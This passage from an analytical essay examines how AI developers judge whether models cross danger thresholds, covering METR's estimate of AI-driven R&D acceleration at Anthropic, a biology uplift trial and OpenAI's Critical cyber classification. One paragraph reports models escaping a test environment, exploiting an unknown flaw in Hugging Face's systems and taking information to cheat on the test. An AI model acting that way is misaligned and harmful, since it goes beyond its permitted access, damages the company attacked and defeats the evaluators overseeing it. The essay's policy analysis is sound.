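METR also did its own study of the acceleration. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions but omits most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Several figures from the study have circulated, and they mean different things.

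| Figure | What it describes | Kind of range |
|---|---|---|
| About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 | METR's overall judgment of how much faster Anthropic's models now improve on well-specified tasks | A judgment, with no stated probability |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with growth before | 95% confidence interval |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same comparison under other choices of method and data | Range across analysts' choices |
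| 1.4 | The same comparison with other developers' models included | Single figure |

The last two come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The newsletter thezvi calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR wrote only that it wouldn't be surprised by values near those ends. The interval with a stated confidence level is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2.

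Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on what has to double. The benchmark comparison measures Anthropic's current progress against its past progress, but according to Benzinga, Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain METR considers that number. If the estimate is right, the same benchmark result gives three different answers.

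| What has to reach 2 | Central value | Range | Rough chance of being above 2 | Missed crossing must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress now ÷ progress before October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 40% | 1.5 times a false alarm |
| The same, counting only the acceleration due to AI | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 20% | 4 times |
| Progress now ÷ progress now without the acceleration due to AI | 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 4% | 22 times |

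For example, if Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without that 0.72, Anthropic would be progressing 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI speeds up its progress by a factor of about 1.6. The rough chances in the table come from treating METR's confidence interval as a probability distribution, the 80% as exact, and any help from AI before October 2025 as part of the normal pace.

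All three ranges include two, so the benchmark evidence doesn't settle the question on any reading. But the readings would lead to different actions. If total progress has to double, a developer should act as though it has crossed the threshold unless a false alarm would be nearly as bad as a missed crossing. If progress has to be twice what it would be without AI, the developer should do so only if it considers a missed crossing more than twenty times as bad as a false alarm.

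Whether progress appears to have crossed a threshold also depends on the baseline period. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy set its threshold at an observed or projected one-year increase in effective training compute equal to two years of growth at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. METR's comparison starts in March 2024, and Infobae reports that METR warned growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes later acceleration look larger. A ratio of growth rates is also meaningful only if a one-point gain represents the same increase in capability anywhere on the index.

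The philosopher Toby Ord questions the benchmark result. According to Rodriguez, he argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he gets an acceleration of only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, and weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion.

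Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't check his reply. Anthropic published enough for them to argue about the 1.9 but redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, which accounts for the difference between a 40% chance and a 4% chance in the table. Readers who trust METR can give the redacted evidence some weight, because seeing it led METR to take the twofold estimate more seriously. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers were not unanimous, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

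Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason to redact them, since the threshold exists because rapid acceleration is dangerous. A regulator or a second evaluator could still review the full evidence in confidence.

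Some of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR gave these ratings little weight because employees answered quickly in informal polls, and because a company doesn't speed up twelvefold when its individual employees do. An engineer who writes code in a twelfth of the time may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

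Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market launch, that it has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic cited the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models. A company can therefore conclude from a forecast that it has crossed a threshold, before any measurement confirms it.

### A laboratory trial with few successes

Thresholds for biological weapons usually concern how much a model helps people. The best direct test so far is a laboratory trial published in 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone on a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

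These percentages represent 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with models greatly reducing novices' chances or nearly tripling them. If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need more than 600 people for an 80% chance.

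The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the separate laboratory tasks, of which participants completed many more. They estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is in the opposite direction from the main result, but the two don't conflict, because both ranges are wide and the outcomes measured are different. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less trust than the planned comparison.

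Developers usually define this kind of threshold in words, such as "significant" help to a novice, so there is no number to compare with the trial's interval. The trial would support "not crossed" if the limit were a threefold increase on a typical task, but it would be inconclusive if the limit were a twofold increase. A reader who takes "no significant effect" to mean "no effect" is concluding "not crossed" without having set a limit.

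The trial also shows only what novices achieved with mid-2025 models, used as novices use them. It can't show what the same people would achieve with more practice or newer models. In CSIS's account, each actor starts with some of the ability needed to cause harm, AI supplies some of what is missing, and the harm becomes feasible once the actor has enough. Experts start with much more than novices. In August 2026, researchers used specially trained models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A single threshold for "biological capability" would have to cover both those researchers and the novices in the trial.

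### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions on advanced cyber requests.

"Cannot rule out" means that the range of abilities consistent with the evidence extends above the limit. This is also true of any untested model, so the phrase is informative only if the developer explains which test results would have ruled out the level and how the model did on those tests. "Critical" could mean that new evidence put the whole range above the limit, or that the company decided to apply the stricter rules while part of the range was still below it.

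In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability, the level below Critical, as a precaution. Showing that a model has reached Critical would need demanding evidence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. One successful attack wouldn't show that a model can do this across many systems.

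The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face provided evidence that laboratory tests can't. CSIS reports OpenAI's preliminary account that its models escaped from a test environment, exploited a previously unknown flaw and moved through Hugging Face's systems to get information that helped them cheat on the test. Because the attack succeeded against a real company, it counters the objection that models can do such things only to artificial targets. It doesn't show how often they would succeed, or whether they could do the same to a better-defended company. Real attacks are also a poor way to gather evidence, because they produce it by causing harm.

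### Acting early or waiting for proof

The severity of a possible disaster is not the only reason to classify a model early. Tests tend to underestimate models' abilities, because elicitation is rarely perfect and realistic tests are often too dangerous to run. Strong security takes months to build, so a developer who waits for proof before starting will have a dangerous model without it. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, so a late classification could come after development has ended.

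Early classification has drawbacks, though. Restrictions on cyber-capable models also affect defenders. According to CSIS, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July attack in hours instead of days. And if a company calls a model Critical both when it has strong evidence of an ability and when it can't rule the ability out, nobody can use the label to track when models gained that ability. The label may also serve as advertising, since calling a model too dangerous to release freely implies that it is highly capable.

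Waiting for proof before saying that a model has crossed a danger threshold keeps the label meaningful and avoids unnecessary restrictions. But the developer usually decides what counts as proof, and it has a commercial interest in setting a high standard. When a model passes a test, the developer can object that the target was too easy or the setting too artificial. For the worst harms, someone could dispute any evidence short of the harm itself.

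It seems better to apply safeguards early but to require strong evidence before saying that a model is above or below the limit. A developer can do both by publishing separately what the evidence shows (that the model is below the limit, above it, or neither) and which rules it is applying. Anthropic could have reported in August that its result of about two was inconclusive, and either said that it was applying the stricter rules anyway or explained why it wasn't. Readers could then disagree with the decision without having to guess what the evidence showed.

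One threshold probably shouldn't trigger every safeguard at once, because some safeguards are more disruptive than others. Closer monitoring of a model inside the company disrupts little and is easy to reverse, so a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold might justify it. Halting a release is far more disruptive, and a company might reasonably want a much higher probability first. If each safeguard had its own required probability, protection would increase gradually as evidence accumulated, and less would depend on whether an estimate was 1.97 or 2.

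Setting these limits well requires an estimate of the possible harm, which a capability score doesn't provide. Murray and colleagues object that developers' frameworks set thresholds for what models can do rather than for risk. They propose estimating risk from how often people attempt an attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does. Aviation regulators can work this way, and they require certain catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. There is very little data on actual harm from AI, so Murray and colleagues rely mainly on expert judgment. A developer who uses their estimates to place a guard band will have to allow for large errors in the estimates of both harm and capability.
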